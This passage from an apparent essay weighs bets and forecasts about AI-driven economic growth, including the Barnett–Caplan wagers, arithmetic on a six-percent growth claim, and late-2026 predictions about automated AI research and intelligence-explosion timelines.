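Barnett argues that an AI workforce can grow much faster than a human one, since factories can make chips faster than people can raise children, and copying software costs very little. Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones. Builders can wait a decade for permits, and regulation has held back nuclear power for even longer. Caplan asks how output could more than double in a year, a much harder test than the 30 percent in the bet.

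When they made this bet, Caplan already expected to lose an earlier bet with Barnett about whether AI could earn top marks in Caplan's economics exams. His misjudging what AI could do is only weak evidence that he is wrong about growth, because the objection to fast growth is about permits and supply chains.

Neither result would settle the six percent claim. If the world economy grew by 10 percent a year for a decade, the claim would be true, but Barnett would lose to Caplan. If it grew by 30 percent in one year and 3 percent in each of the other nine, Barnett would win, but average growth would be 5.4 percent, below the 6.9 percent that the claim requires. One strength of the bets is that they measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound like the one in 2021 would hardly count.

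### Recent forecasts of AI itself

Several well-known commentators changed their forecasts in November 2026, but mostly their forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel bases the new forecast on the idea that automated AI research will produce many years' worth of progress in one year.

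In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that current models' poor ability to learn still limits how productive they are, and that it is wrong to assume they could already automate all office work. These claims are not a forecast of growth.

Others doubt that AI will improve so quickly. Noahpinion describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each step in AI progress has cost more than the last. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

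Erdil expects a slower path than Patel. In the November debate, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other debater, gave it more than a 50 percent chance. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Full automation in 2040 could still be early enough for the six percent claim to hold. If world per-capita GDP grew by two percent a year from 2034 to 2040, it would have to grow by about 12 percent a year from then until 2044 to average six percent over the decade. In Erdil's GATE model, growth reaches that rate when AI has automated only 40 percent of tasks. The economists in the Karger survey expect less than a third of that rate in the United States, even two decades after AI has outperformed people at most tasks.
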